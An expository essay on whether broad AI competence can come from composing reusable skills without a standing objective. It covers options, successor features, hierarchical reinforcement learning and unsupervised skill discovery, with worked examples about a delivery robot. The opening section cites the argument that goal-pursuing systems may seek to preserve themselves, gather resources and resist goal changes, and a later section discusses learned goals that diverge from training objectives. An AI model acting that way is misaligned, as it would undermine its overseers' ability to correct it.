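# Skill Libraries and Goal-Directed Control: Can Broad Competence Come from Composing Skills Without One Overall Objective?

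## What it would mean to be broadly competent without one overall objective

A skill library is a collection of procedures, such as opening a door or drawing a chart from a table of figures, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps to reuse on later tasks. Researchers have built such libraries for video game characters, robots and software assistants that run on language models. Most of this work is very recent. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change with use and on closely related systems. Of these, 103 date from 2026, although the survey stopped collecting papers at the end of May.

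These libraries bear on an older question about where broad competence comes from. A system might become good at many things by pursuing one general objective well and learning the abilities it requires, or by combining many separate skills without an overall objective.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue for a single objective. They give the example of a kitchen robot whose only goal is a clean kitchen. To do well, it must tell dirty utensils from clean ones, remember where things are, predict messes from what people say, and persuade young children to make less mess. In their view, a single goal also determines how perception, memory, language and social skill fit together, which is an open problem when each ability is built for its own sake. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects broad systems to coordinate narrower ones, each trained in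 depth on its own job. For example, a driving system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child run after a ball, though this is common on playgrounds. A separate component that models how people behave can therefore make the driving safer.

If broad competence requires the general pursuit of goals, anyone who builds a broadly capable system also builds something that pursues goals, and has to worry about which ones. That may not follow if broad competence can come from combining parts. The worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that very different final goals would all give a system reason to preserve itself, gather resources and protect its goals from change. Drexler accepts the argument only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A translation program whose task ends with the current sentence would gain nothing from gathering resources.

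### A delivery robot and its skills

Suppose a delivery robot that drives itself around an office building can open doors, fetch a cup, fill it at a tap and light a lamp. Someone in a dark storeroom asks for a drink of water. The robot has never taken anything to the storeroom, and none of its four abilities is enough on its own to do so.

Each ability is a *skill*, a reusable procedure for a limited job. For the door, the engineers might have trained a *policy*, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Here it would take in a camera image and output an arm movement. A common way to train a policy is reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a number, called a *reward*, at each step, and the learning process adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) use a reward of −0.04 for every step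 and +1 or −1 at the end. With those numbers, a robot that opens the door in 10 steps receives a total of 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.60, and one that needs 20 steps receives 0.20. Training will therefore favour opening the door quickly, even though nobody wrote a rule about speed.

A skill does not have to be a trained policy. The filling skill could be a short program, and the lamp skill could be written instructions, a paragraph long, for a language model to follow. Li found that researchers use the word "skill" for six things: programs, written lessons, packaged folders of instructions, small add-ons to a neural network's weights, records of past episodes, and bare labels for a role. Li considers the last two borderline because a record or a label is not quite a procedure you can run.

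To be reusable, a skill needs other parts besides its procedure. *SoK* (2026), a paper that systematizes work on skills for language-model agents, gives a skill four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy, a condition for when it stops, and an interface through which other software can call it by name. The robot's filling skill applies when the gripper holds an empty cup under a tap, and stops when the water nears the brim or something has gone wrong. A skill's policy can call another skill instead of taking an elementary action, so the engineers could write a "get water" skill that consists almost entirely of calls to "fetch cup" and "fill cup".

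The robot's four skills make up its *skill library*. A *controller* must still decide which skill runs next. *Composition* means building behaviour for a new task by selecting, ordering or nesting existing skills. For the storeroom, the controller might have the robot open the door, light the lamp, go back for a cup, fill it and return.

Real systems have the same division of labour. *OpenGo* (2026) describes a robotic dog with a library of callable skills and an agent that selects, sequences and adapts them. A new skill enters the library only after code review and a trial in simulation. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) treats composition as a prediction problem. A model takes a task, a description of the environment and a library of 196 skills (one compares water levels with thresholds and counts flood days), and outputs a short, ordered list of skills. The system then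 loads their instructions, in that order, into the context of the agent that does the work. The library stays fixed during training, which separates combining skills from making new ones.

Combining skills can fail even when the controller picks the right ones. Suppose the storeroom door swings shut while the robot is at the tap. The door-opening policy was trained with an empty gripper, but the gripper now holds a full cup, so the robot spills the water even though each skill works alone. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) warns of this kind of failure and reports that repairing a skill to work after one particular skill carried over only weakly when it followed a different one. Those experiments used skills stored in a model's weights, so for skills written as text or code, the result is only a reason to test. Testing would take a lot of work, since a library of 196 skills has 196 × 195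 = 38,220 ordered pairs, and sequences of three would add more.

### Three senses of "objective"

People who ask whether the robot "has an objective" may mean any of three things. A *training objective* is the quantity that a learning process increases, whether or not the trained system represents it. A *supplied goal* comes from outside for one task, such as a user's request. A *standing objective* is a goal the system carries from task to task and uses to settle conflicts between them. The "one overall objective" here is a standing objective. The robot can have any one of the three without the other two.

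Suppose first that the robot runs only its door-opening policy. Training adjusted the policy to earn more reward for open doors, so there was a training objective. But nobody has asked the robot for anything. The policy turns images of doors into arm movements whether or not anyone wants to go through, and it carries nothing over from one door to the next.

Now suppose that the engineers skipped training and wrote every skill by hand, along with a planning program that searches for a sequence of skills ending in whatever state a user requests. When the person in the storeroom asks for water to be brought there, the robot has a supplied goal until the cup arrives and the program erases that goal. The robot never had a training objective, and it has no goal between requests.

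The same engineers could instead give the planner one permanent instruction, to minimize the number of thirsty people in the building, and let nobody make requests. This robot would have a standing objective. It would start work each morning without being asked, and if a lamp on the third floor needed lighting while somebody on the first floor was thirsty, the instruction would determine which it handled first.

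Confusion between training objectives and the other two is especially common, because the reward in reinforcement learning looks so much like a goal of the system. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for, using a bottle cap as an example. A designer searched for a shape that keeps water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Drexler makes a related point about training agents on several Atari video games. Researchers could not simply add up the scores from different games as if they all measured one kind of value. They had to keep rescaling the scores so that each gave a useful signal for learning, which is how one would treat a training tool rather than an agent's values.

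A learned system may still contain a goal, and that goal may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might head for the doors or, just as competently, for the red objects, since both habits would have earned the same reward in training. They call the training objective the "base objective" and an objective that the learned system uses in its own search a "mesa-objective". A mesa-objective is a standing objective only if it persists from task to task. A planner that searches for a route through one maze and then stops has an objective only for that search.

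The distinction also limits what *Reward is enough* could establish. The paper discusses the problem an agent has to solve and sets aside how the agent works inside. Even if one reward could produce every ability the paper lists, that would not show whether the trained agent had that reward as its own goal.

### Toolboxes, pipelines and app stores

Something can be widely capable without having a goal. A toolbox lets its owner hang a door, mend a chair or take a bicycle apart, but it isn't trying to bring anything about. Saying that it has the objective of behaving like a toolbox predicts nothing new about it, because any object can be given an objective of that sort. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues reject the same move for a bottle cap as neither interesting nor useful.

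Command-line programs are closer to a skill library than hammers are, because programs are procedures. A user can join small programs so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. One program splits a document into words, another sorts them, and another counts repeats. Together they produce a table of word frequencies that none of them could produce alone. This is full composition, with the user as the controller. If the user saves the chain as a script, it becomes a new skill that runs without further thought. The user had a purpose when building the chain, but the script will count words even for people who have no use for the result.

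An app store offers thousands of programs from competing companies, and each customer picks a few. The company that runs the store and the developers all have their own aims, but the collection as a whole has no single objective. Drexler similarly argues that a set of competing AI services need not maximize any one quantity, though he grants that somebody could combine services into a single agent that does.

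The toolbox has an owner, the programs have a user and the store has customers, and these people decide what is worth doing and what to use. So the comparison shows that the parts can lack goals, but it leaves open what happens when a machine does the choosing. The broad competence in dispute belongs to a system that can carry out an unfamiliar request without a person choosing the steps, as the delivery robot must.

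### A working sense of "goal-directed"

Here, a system is *goal-directed* if it chooses actions because of their outcomes, so that its choice changes when the outcomes change. The idea comes from experiments on animals, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) uses to separate goals from habits. Suppose a rat learns to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old place with very little retraining, psychologists take that as evidence of a goal; if it keeps running there, it has a habit.

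The robot's controller could be of either sort. It could follow a fixed list, on which a request for a drink triggers "fetch cup, fill cup, deliver", or it could use a *world model*, which is information that can be used to predict the result of each action. If a plumber has shut off the nearest tap and the robot has been told, the list still sends it to that tap, and the cup stays empty. The controller with the world model predicts this and picks a different tap. An engineer could add a line about dry taps to the list, and the two controllers would then behave alike in this case but differ in some other. Researchers have proposed formal tests for such borderline systems.

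Abel and Ho point out that combining behaviours differs from combining goals, which matters for any system built by combination. In their example, a rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue one or, on another occasion, the big piece and a small pink one. Each pair of goals has its own best path. If the rat averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small pieces, whereas if it combines the goals before planning, it collects all three. Skill libraries usually put behaviours in order instead of averaging them, which is less destructive but can still be inefficient. A robot that finishes its water errand before starting its lamp errand will complete both, but it will drive the length of the corridor twice. A robot that planned for both at once would light the lamp on its way past.

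According to the *composition thesis*, broad competence can come from having enough reusable skills, each good at a limited job, and a way to combine them. A system with these could handle unforeseen tasks without carrying an objective of its own from one task to the next.

According to the *relocation reply*, something has to choose among the skills, and choosing well on unfamiliar tasks means choosing skills for their expected outcomes. Composing skills would then move the objective into the controller without removing it.

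## Skills and controllers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has exact definitions of a skill and a controller, and an equation for the best choice among skills. The definitions and equation help with the dispute between the composition thesis and the relocation reply because we can identify where reward enters the equation and change the reward without changing any skill.

### Options

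Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the *option* as a formal version of a skill. An option has three parts: an *initiation set* of states, or situations, in which it may start; an internal policy; and a *termination condition*, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open.

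A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a controller can use the same method to compare a small turn of the wheels with a trip to the kitchen. Running one option after another makes a new option, and an option can call others, as the "get water" skill did.

In the simplest case, an option's policy and termination condition depend only on the current state. The option can't give up after a minute at a jammed lock, because the current state doesn't include how long the robot has been trying. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow an option's decisions to depend on everything that has happened since it started.

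None of an option's three parts is a reward, so the option can run without an objective even if its policy was trained on one.

### The controller's equation

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and action. Each choice lasts one step, but an option can last many. Opening a door might take 10 steps and fetching a cup 40. Sutton and colleagues proved that a controller that picks from a fixed set of options, and runs each to its end, faces a *semi-Markov decision process*, which differs only in that a choice can last for a varying number of steps. Choosing well requires information about how much reward an option will collect, where it will stop and how long it will take, but not about how it works inside.

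The length of an option matters because of the *discount rate*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much. The value V(s) of a state s is the largest total of discounted reward that the controller can expect from there with the options it has. It obeys a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a state by the values of the states that can follow:

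V(s) = max over o of E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′) ]

Here o ranges over the options that can start in s, k is the number of steps the option runs, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way, and s′ is the state where it stops. E is the average over all chance outcomes. In each state, the best controller picks an option that reaches the maximum.

The terms r₁ to rₖ are the rewards the option collects while it runs, and V(s′) covers all the reward the controller can collect afterwards. The skills affect the calculation through which options are available, what each one does and where it stops. The reward used to train a skill need not appear in it. For example, the engineers may have trained the door-opening policy for speed, while the controller's reward counts only delivered drinks.

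Suppose the delivery robot is at its charging station and has two options. Option A takes 4 steps and gives a reward of 10 on the last step, and option B takes 2 steps and gives a reward of 7 on the last. Either option ends the working day, so V(s′) is zero. A reward on the first step counts in full, so A's reward is discounted three times and B's once.

| Discount rate | Option A | Option B | Better choice |
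|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 | 7 × 0.9 = 6.30 | A |
| 0.7 | 10 × 0.7³ = 3.43 | 7 × 0.7 = 4.90 | B |

The robot's choice changes at a discount rate γ of about 0.84, where 10γ³ equals 7γ. The library holds the same two options with the same policies on either side of that value, so an engineer who inspected only the skills could not tell which one the robot will run.

If the robot instead returns to the station after each option and continues indefinitely, V(s′) is no longer zero. At a discount rate of 0.9, always choosing A is worth 7.29 / (1 − 0.9⁴) = 21.2, and always choosing B is worth 6.3 / (1 − 0.9²) = 33.2. B is now better at the same rate where A was better before, because it frees the robot for its next job two steps sooner. A controller that compared only the discounted reward from a single run would wrongly choose A.

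The equation defines the best choice, but controllers can find it in different ways. One with a world model can recalculate the values whenever the rewards change. Another can learn by trial and error, storing an estimated value for each option in each state. Sutton and colleagues show that the usual learning methods for single actions carry over to options. If A's reward fell to 5, the controller with stored values would keep choosing A until experience had corrected them.

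Options can make good plans much faster to find, although a controller that picked single actions could ultimately do just as well. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms, where each move goes the intended way two times in three. They supplied eight options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. When the goal was in a doorway, a planner using only these options had a complete and optimal plan after two rounds of calculation. By then, a planner using single moves had accurate values only for cells within two moves of the goal.

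They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. None of the eight doorway options stops there, so a robot using only those options could never fully solve the task and would reach the goal only by chance on its way between doorways. Even a perfect controller is limited in this way if the skills in its library stop in the wrong places. When they added single moves, the planner had close to correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

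### Combining skills for a new reward

When the reward changes, an agent normally has to solve the Bellman equation again. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that avoids most of this work when tasks share an environment and differ only in their rewards. For each skill, the method stores what the skill will bring about without assigning it a reward.

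The method starts from a list of *features*, measured quantities such as whether the robot has just picked up a cup or lit a lamp. A task is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward at each step is the weighted sum of the features. For each skill, the system learns *successor features*, written ψ, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the system takes a given action now and follows the skill from then on. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives the value of that course of action for the task. The system needs only a new w to evaluate every stored skill on a new task.

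To choose an action, the system uses *generalized policy improvement*. For each action it can take now, it computes the value of taking the action once and then following skill 1 for good, then does the same for skill 2, and so on through the library. It takes the action with the highest number it has found and repeats the calculation in the next state:

chosen action in s = the a with the largest value of max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w

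The system compares the skills again at every step instead of committing to one, so its behaviour can differ from that of every skill in the library.

### A cup, a lamp and a task vector

Suppose the delivery robot can go from its starting point to room A, where it picks up a cup on entering, or to room B, where it lights a lamp and the episode ends. From room A it can stop or go on to room B. The library holds two skills. Skill 1 fetches the cup and stops. Skill 2 goes straight to the lamp from wherever the robot is. The features are cups and lamps, in that order. An episode has at most two moves, so discounting can be left out for now.

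| Position | Next move | Totals if skill 1 follows | Totals if skill 2 follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Start | Go to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Room A | Stop | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Room A | Go to B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Let the task be w = (1, 1), so that a cup and a lamp are worth 1 each. Under the combination rule, going to room A is worth 2, because skill 2 would continue from there to the lamp. Going straight to room B is worth 1, so the robot goes to room A. Once there, continuing is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot continues and earns 2 in total. Either skill run alone from the start would earn only 1.

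With w = (1, −1), the robot should avoid the lamp, perhaps because someone is asleep in room B. Going to room A is worth 1 if skill 1 follows and 0 if skill 2 follows, and going to room B is worth −1, so the robot fetches the cup. In room A, stopping is worth 0 and going on is worth −1, so it stops. With w = (−1, 1), it would skip the cup and go straight to the lamp.

The table of totals is the same in all three cases. The goal is specified by w, and the library contains only what each skill would bring about. With the same skills, w is a supplied goal if a person sets it for each request, but a standing objective if the engineers fix it once and the robot applies it every day. The system may also have to estimate w from the rewards it receives, which Barreto and colleagues treat as an ordinary prediction problem. They compare w to the taste of an animal that values water more when it is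 thirsty and food more when it is hungry.

### How good the combination must be

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the stored totals are exact, the combined behaviour does at least as well from every state as the best stored skill for that state. If the resulting values are wrong by at most ε, the combined behaviour can fall short of that skill by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. When γ is 0.9, the maximum shortfall is 20ε.

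The rule can match the best single skill and still earn much less than is possible, as a small change to the library shows. Suppose that skill 2 still goes from the start to the lamp but would stop if it were ever in room A. Running alone, it behaves as before, since it never passes through room A. Now let the lamp be worth slightly more than the cup, with w = (1, 1.1). Going to room A is worth 1 whichever skill follows, and going to room B is worth 1.1. The robot therefore takes the lamp and earns 1.1, although collecting both the cup and the lamp would have earned 2.1. The guarantee holds, because no stored skill earns more than 1.1 on its own. But the rule values each possible next action as if a single stored skill took over afterward, and no stored skill continues from the cup to the lamp. The original success therefore depended on skill 2 having learned what to do in a room that it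 never visits on its own.

A further theorem limits how far the combination can fall short of the best possible behaviour on the new task. This loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the size of the largest feature vector times the distance between the new w and the nearest w that a stored skill solves optimally, plus the same penalty for errors. With the original skills and a discount rate of 0.9, skill 1 is optimal for (1, 0) and skill 2 for (0, 1), and each is at distance 1 from (1, 1). The theorem then allows a loss of up to 20, although the highest possible return is only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. It would guarantee a loss below 0.2 only for a new task within 0.01 of an old one. The theorem supports the idea that a system should do well on tasks very like those it has solved, but it guarantees little on unfamiliar ones.

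The experiments went better than these worst cases. In one, a simulated agent crossed four rooms and collected or avoided three classes of object. The objects' values changed at random every 20,000 steps, over 250 tasks. The agent's average reward per task was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as learning without reuse. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on four target positions also improved on eight others. But the researchers had given the system a feature for the distance to each of the twelve targets, so the eight new tasks were new weightings of features it already had.

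### Chords and logical operations

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, extended the method to options that stop. They compare each skill to a piano key and a weighted combination of skills to a chord. A separate learner, the "player", picks the weights, runs the combined option until it ends, and then picks again. The task's reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features, because the player can play different chords in sequence.

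In one of their experiments, an agent had to keep two nutrients within healthy limits by walking to food. It had one option for seeking each nutrient, and the player could set it to seek more of a nutrient, seek less of it or ignore it. Excluding the case where both are ignored, two learned options give 3² − 1 = 8 chords. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions, and the keyboard combined these skills to make it walk in directions between them. Because the keyboard combines the skills' goals instead of their movements, it avoids the failure of the rat that averages two paths.

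The player therefore acts as a controller and learns from the task's reward. Each skill is a way of pursuing one quantity, and the player sets how much of each quantity to pursue at a given moment.

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) also combines tasks, using the logical operators "and", "or" and "not". If one task rewards reaching the left side of an area and another rewards reaching the bottom, their "and" rewards only the bottom left corner. Ordinary value functions can't be combined this way, because they record how to reach the nearest rewarded place, which may not be the corner. The paper therefore uses a value function with a separate entry for every goal, and proves that the system can then behave optimally on any logical combination of the tasks without more training. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes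 and that tasks differ only in which end states are rewarded, but breaking these assumptions did little harm in the paper's tests.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that the method needs only two value functions, one from a task where every goal gives a high reward and one from a task where none does. For a new task, the system takes the entries for wanted goals from the first function and the entries for all other goals from the second. With 10 goals, the original method required 6 base tasks, but 2 are enough to cover all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of wanted goals. In this setting, composing skills amounts to editing the list of wanted goals, which comes from outside the library.

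The simplification fails when actions have uncertain outcomes, because the best way to reach one goal then depends on the other goals in the set. For example, a robot heading for the cup might skid into the lamp room, so whether it should risk the short route depends on whether the lamp is also a wanted goal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample in which every set of wanted goals may need its own policy, so the number of policies doubles with each added goal.

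All these guarantees assume that someone has already supplied the features, the basic skills and the weights or goals. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) replaces the handcrafted options used in earlier work with the option keyboard with options that the system derives from its own movements. Other methods train skills to differ from one another or, like option-critic, learn the options and controller together from one task reward. The guarantees also assume that the environment behaves as it did in training. If someone locks room B, the delivery robot's table of totals is wrong, and a new w cannot correct it.

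### How much comes from the hierarchy itself

Researchers have often defended hierarchy by arguing that hierarchical systems can learn tasks that flat systems, which choose every action directly, fail to learn. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a *hierarchical deep Q-network* with two levels. The upper level, called the "meta-controller", picks a goal for the lower level, such as a place to reach. The lower level picks actions until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. The environment's reward trains only the upper level. The lower level learns from an internal reward for reaching the goal it receives, so its goals are supplied goals, although they come from another part of the same system.

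They tested a simple version, with tables in place of neural networks, on a row of six positions. The agent starts at the second. A move to the left always works, while a move to the right works half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends at the first position, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth and 0.01 if it has not. Ordinary learning ended up with a reward of 0.01, while the two-level system averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tries to move right reaches the sixth position one time in five, so the best possible average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208. The two-level system found the better strategy and achieved a little over 60% of that maximum.

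Such a result does not show why the hierarchy helped. The task might be easier to learn because the upper level makes fewer, more meaningful decisions. Or the upper level might help only through *exploration*, the gathering of varied experience, by sending the agent to places that random single moves would rarely reach. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments designed to separate these explanations.

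The experiments compared hierarchical and flat systems on four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push a block aside to reach a target, or push a small block to a target in one of two layouts. Each system trained for 10 million steps, and results were averaged over 5 runs. Hierarchical systems did well, while flat ones made almost no progress. In the best hierarchical system, every 10 steps the upper level set a new position for the robot to reach.

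One experiment tested whether hierarchy makes learning easier by training a flat "shadow" agent alongside a hierarchical one. The shadow agent chose joint movements directly, but 30% of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. It performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, which suggests that good data can make learning possible without the upper level's more meaningful choices. The shadow agent did need *multi-step rewards*, updating its estimates from the sum of several rewards in a row (three worked best). A flat agent with multi-step rewards but no borrowed experience made little or no progress.

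Next, they removed the hierarchy and kept only its style of exploration. One method trained one agent on the task and another to reach randomly chosen positions, and switched between them at random while gathering data, giving the first agent 80% of the turns. The other method trained five agents on the task and picked one at random to act for several steps at a time. They tested both non-hierarchical methods on four tasks, and these matched the hierarchy in six of the eight comparisons. The two failures were on different tasks, so at least one of the methods did as well as the hierarchy on every task.

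Nachum and colleagues attribute most of hierarchy's benefit to exploration, though they give no percentages. Multi-step rewards also contribute, but a flat agent can use them just as well. The upper level's more meaningful choices had a negligible effect on training itself. The successful flat methods still kept several policies in separate neural networks, and merging them reduced performance. So some division into parts was useful even without a learned controller to choose among them.

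This removes some of the support that the success of hierarchical systems seemed to give the composition thesis. Those systems did well on hard tasks, but a flat policy could do as well on these four once exploration had covered enough of the environment. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether hierarchy helps a system transfer skills to new tasks, which is the purpose of a skill library.

### Hierarchical control in 2025 and 2026

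Recent work has repeated the finding about exploration on a much larger scale. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 40 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game in which a winning human game usually takes tens of thousands of turns. They built on Scalable Option Learning, a 2025 method in which each option has its own reward function and a controller trained on the task reward decides which option runs. In the newer method, the controller mixes the reward functions instead of picking one. It is trained on a reward for revealing new parts of the map, and it can mix that reward with four others, for going back up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. A lower-level policy takes the weights as input and pursues the mixture for 1 to 128 steps. Each of the five rewards has three possible weights, so there are 3⁵ = 243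 combinations of weights.

This method resembles the option keyboard, but it trains both levels together instead of computing combinations from separately trained skills. It therefore lacks the keyboard's guarantee, and its lower level must be trained on the combinations.

Matthews and colleagues motivate the wider choice with a 2017 theorem about what a controller loses by working through options. Part of the loss comes from the time the controller takes to learn, and the rest comes from the gap between the best behaviour its options allow and the best behaviour possible. Learning can shrink the first part, but the second grows with every step, however good the controller becomes. The doorway options had the same limit when the goal was in the middle of a room.

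The new method learned more slowly than the other methods at first, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and ended with a higher average score over 5 runs. Adding reward functions generally improved the new method but worsened the older one, which had to pick one reward at a time. One branch of the dungeon lies up a staircase, so an agent that only descends will miss it. The new method found this branch about twice as often as the next best agent.

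Matthews and colleagues tested whether the controller helped by giving more weight to distant rewards. In runs of 8 billion steps, they changed the controller's discount rate and kept the lower level's at 0.999. This made little difference, and even with a controller rate close to 0.99, the method still beat a flat agent with a rate of 0.9995. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01% of its size, compared with 61% at 0.9995. They conclude that the gain probably came from better exploration, since the controller could keep adjusting the rewards that guided the agent. They add that flat methods are still the usual choice in practice when a system learns by interacting with its environment.

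So a controller trained on a long-run reward can improve a system without doing much long-range planning. But the experiment covers only one game with one task reward, and the controller's choices may matter more when tasks vary and the system has to reuse old skills.

Zhao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied planning in environments that differ from those used in training. One of its systems, Skipper, breaks a task into smaller sub-tasks and focuses on the parts of the environment that matter for each, and it coped better with unfamiliar environments. Zhao also found that most systems that generate their own targets while planning treated every target as reachable, and so planned around states they could never reach. A learned check that rejected infeasible targets improved several kinds of planning system. An option's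 initiation set and termination condition give a controller some protection from this problem because they record where a skill can start and where it may end, but a controller that generates its own sub-goals has to learn which of them are possible.

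## Skills learned without a task reward

The methods for combining skills assume that a library already exists, and its skills usually come from rewards designed for particular tasks. Researchers have also trained skills before introducing any tasks, by giving the system a body, an environment and a reward for behaving in many different ways. If these skills served most later tasks well, a library could become broad without anyone listing the tasks it should cover.

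### Rewarding skills for being recognizable

Suppose the delivery robot has four numbered skills, and before training it drives around at random under each one. At the start of each episode, a program draws one of the numbers and passes it to the robot's policy as an extra input. A second neural network, the *discriminator*, receives only the robot's state and predicts the number. The policy gets more reward when the prediction is more accurate. No one chooses where skill 3 should go, but if it happens to end up near the kitchen slightly more often than the others, the discriminator learns to predict 3 there. The policy then gets more reward by going to the kitchen whenever its number is 3, so the small difference grows.

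This procedure increases the *mutual information* between skills and states, which measures how much an observer learns about one from seeing the other. Write Z for the skill and S for the state. The *entropy* H(Z), the average of −log p(z), measures the observer's uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and H(Z|S) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information is the difference:

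I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = E[ log p(z|s) − log p(z) ]

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing skill z, p(z|s) is the probability that skill z is running when the robot is in state s, and E averages over the skills and the states they visit. Calculating p(z|s) exactly would mean adding up everything that every skill might do, so the method uses the discriminator's estimate, q(z|s), instead. The substitution can only lower the average:

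E[ log p(z|s) ] − E[ log q(z|s) ] = average over s of KL( p(·|s) ‖ q(·|s) ) ≥ 0

KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. It follows that

I(S; Z) ≥ E[ log q(z|s) − log p(z) ]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the mutual information. Training the discriminator brings the bound closer to the true value, and training the policy raises it. The DIAYN method, from *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), uses the quantity in the brackets as the reward at each step.

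With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. The reward then depends only on the probability that the discriminator assigns to the skill that is running:

| Probability for the running skill | Calculation | Reward in nats (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | log 0.10 − log 0.25 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (chance) | log 0.25 − log 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | log 0.50 − log 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | log 1.00 − log 0.25 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |

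The term −log p(z) adds the same 1.39 to the reward at every step, but it still affects what the policy learns. Because log q(z|s) is never above zero, the reward without this constant would be negative or at best zero, and the policy would do best by ending the episode as soon as possible. Adding the constant makes the reward for each step positive as long as the discriminator does better than chance.

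DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible by adding a term H(A|S, Z), the entropy of its actions A. A skill that acts randomly near another skill's territory will often enter it and become hard to recognize, so training pushes it toward a part of the environment with more room. Without this term, the best pair of skills on a simple grid divides the cells into two equal halves.

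Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), an earlier method published by Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra in 2016, used the same basic idea but gave the discriminator only the final state. VIC also learned how often to draw each skill. Eysenbach and colleagues found that VIC soon drew only a handful on a simulated running body. It drew distinctive skills more often, so those got more practice and the rest never improved. DIAYN avoids this by keeping all skills equally likely throughout training.

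### What the skills could do

DIAYN's tests included three simulated robots with legs, called half cheetah, hopper and ant. The half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. DIAYN rewards falling over as much as running, provided that the discriminator can recognize it. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but not in a straight line.

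To use the skills on a task, Eysenbach and colleagues first took whichever skill scored highest on the task's reward and trained it further. This was faster than training from scratch on all three bodies, although the comparison leaves out the time spent learning the skills. They also trained a controller to choose among the skills, picking a new one every 10 steps to get the half cheetah over hurdles and every 100 steps to get the ant to five waypoints in order. The controller beat three methods without a hierarchy. The ant was rewarded only at waypoints, so much of the benefit may have come from better exploration, as Nachum and colleagues found for other hierarchical systems. The ant did better still when the discriminator saw only its centre of mass, a restriction chosen by people who knew that the task would involve travelling.

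### Skills that a planner can predict

A controller also has to know where a skill will take the robot next. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, built this into the training objective. Their method, DADS, maximizes the mutual information between the skill and the next state s′, given the current state:

I(s′; z | s) = H(s′|s) − H(s′|s, z)

The first term is large when different skills lead to different next states, and the second is small when each skill's next state is easy to predict. DADS replaces the discriminator with a model q(s′|s, z) that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. To compute the reward, DADS divides the model's probability of the observed next state under the running skill by the average probability of that state under randomly drawn skills, then takes the logarithm. If the draw contains each of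 four skills once and only the running skill could have led to the new state, the reward is again log 4.

The trained model is a world model whose actions are skills. When someone supplies a task reward, a planner generates many sequences of skills and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It adds up the task reward along each predicted path and generates new sequences closer to those that scored well. After a few rounds, it runs the first skill for a fixed number of steps and plans again. The task reward determines which skill runs, but it played no part in training the skills or the model. If a user moves the goal from the tap to the storeroom, the planner will choose a different sequence from the same library, so the planner is goal-directed even though nobody trained the skills for either destination.

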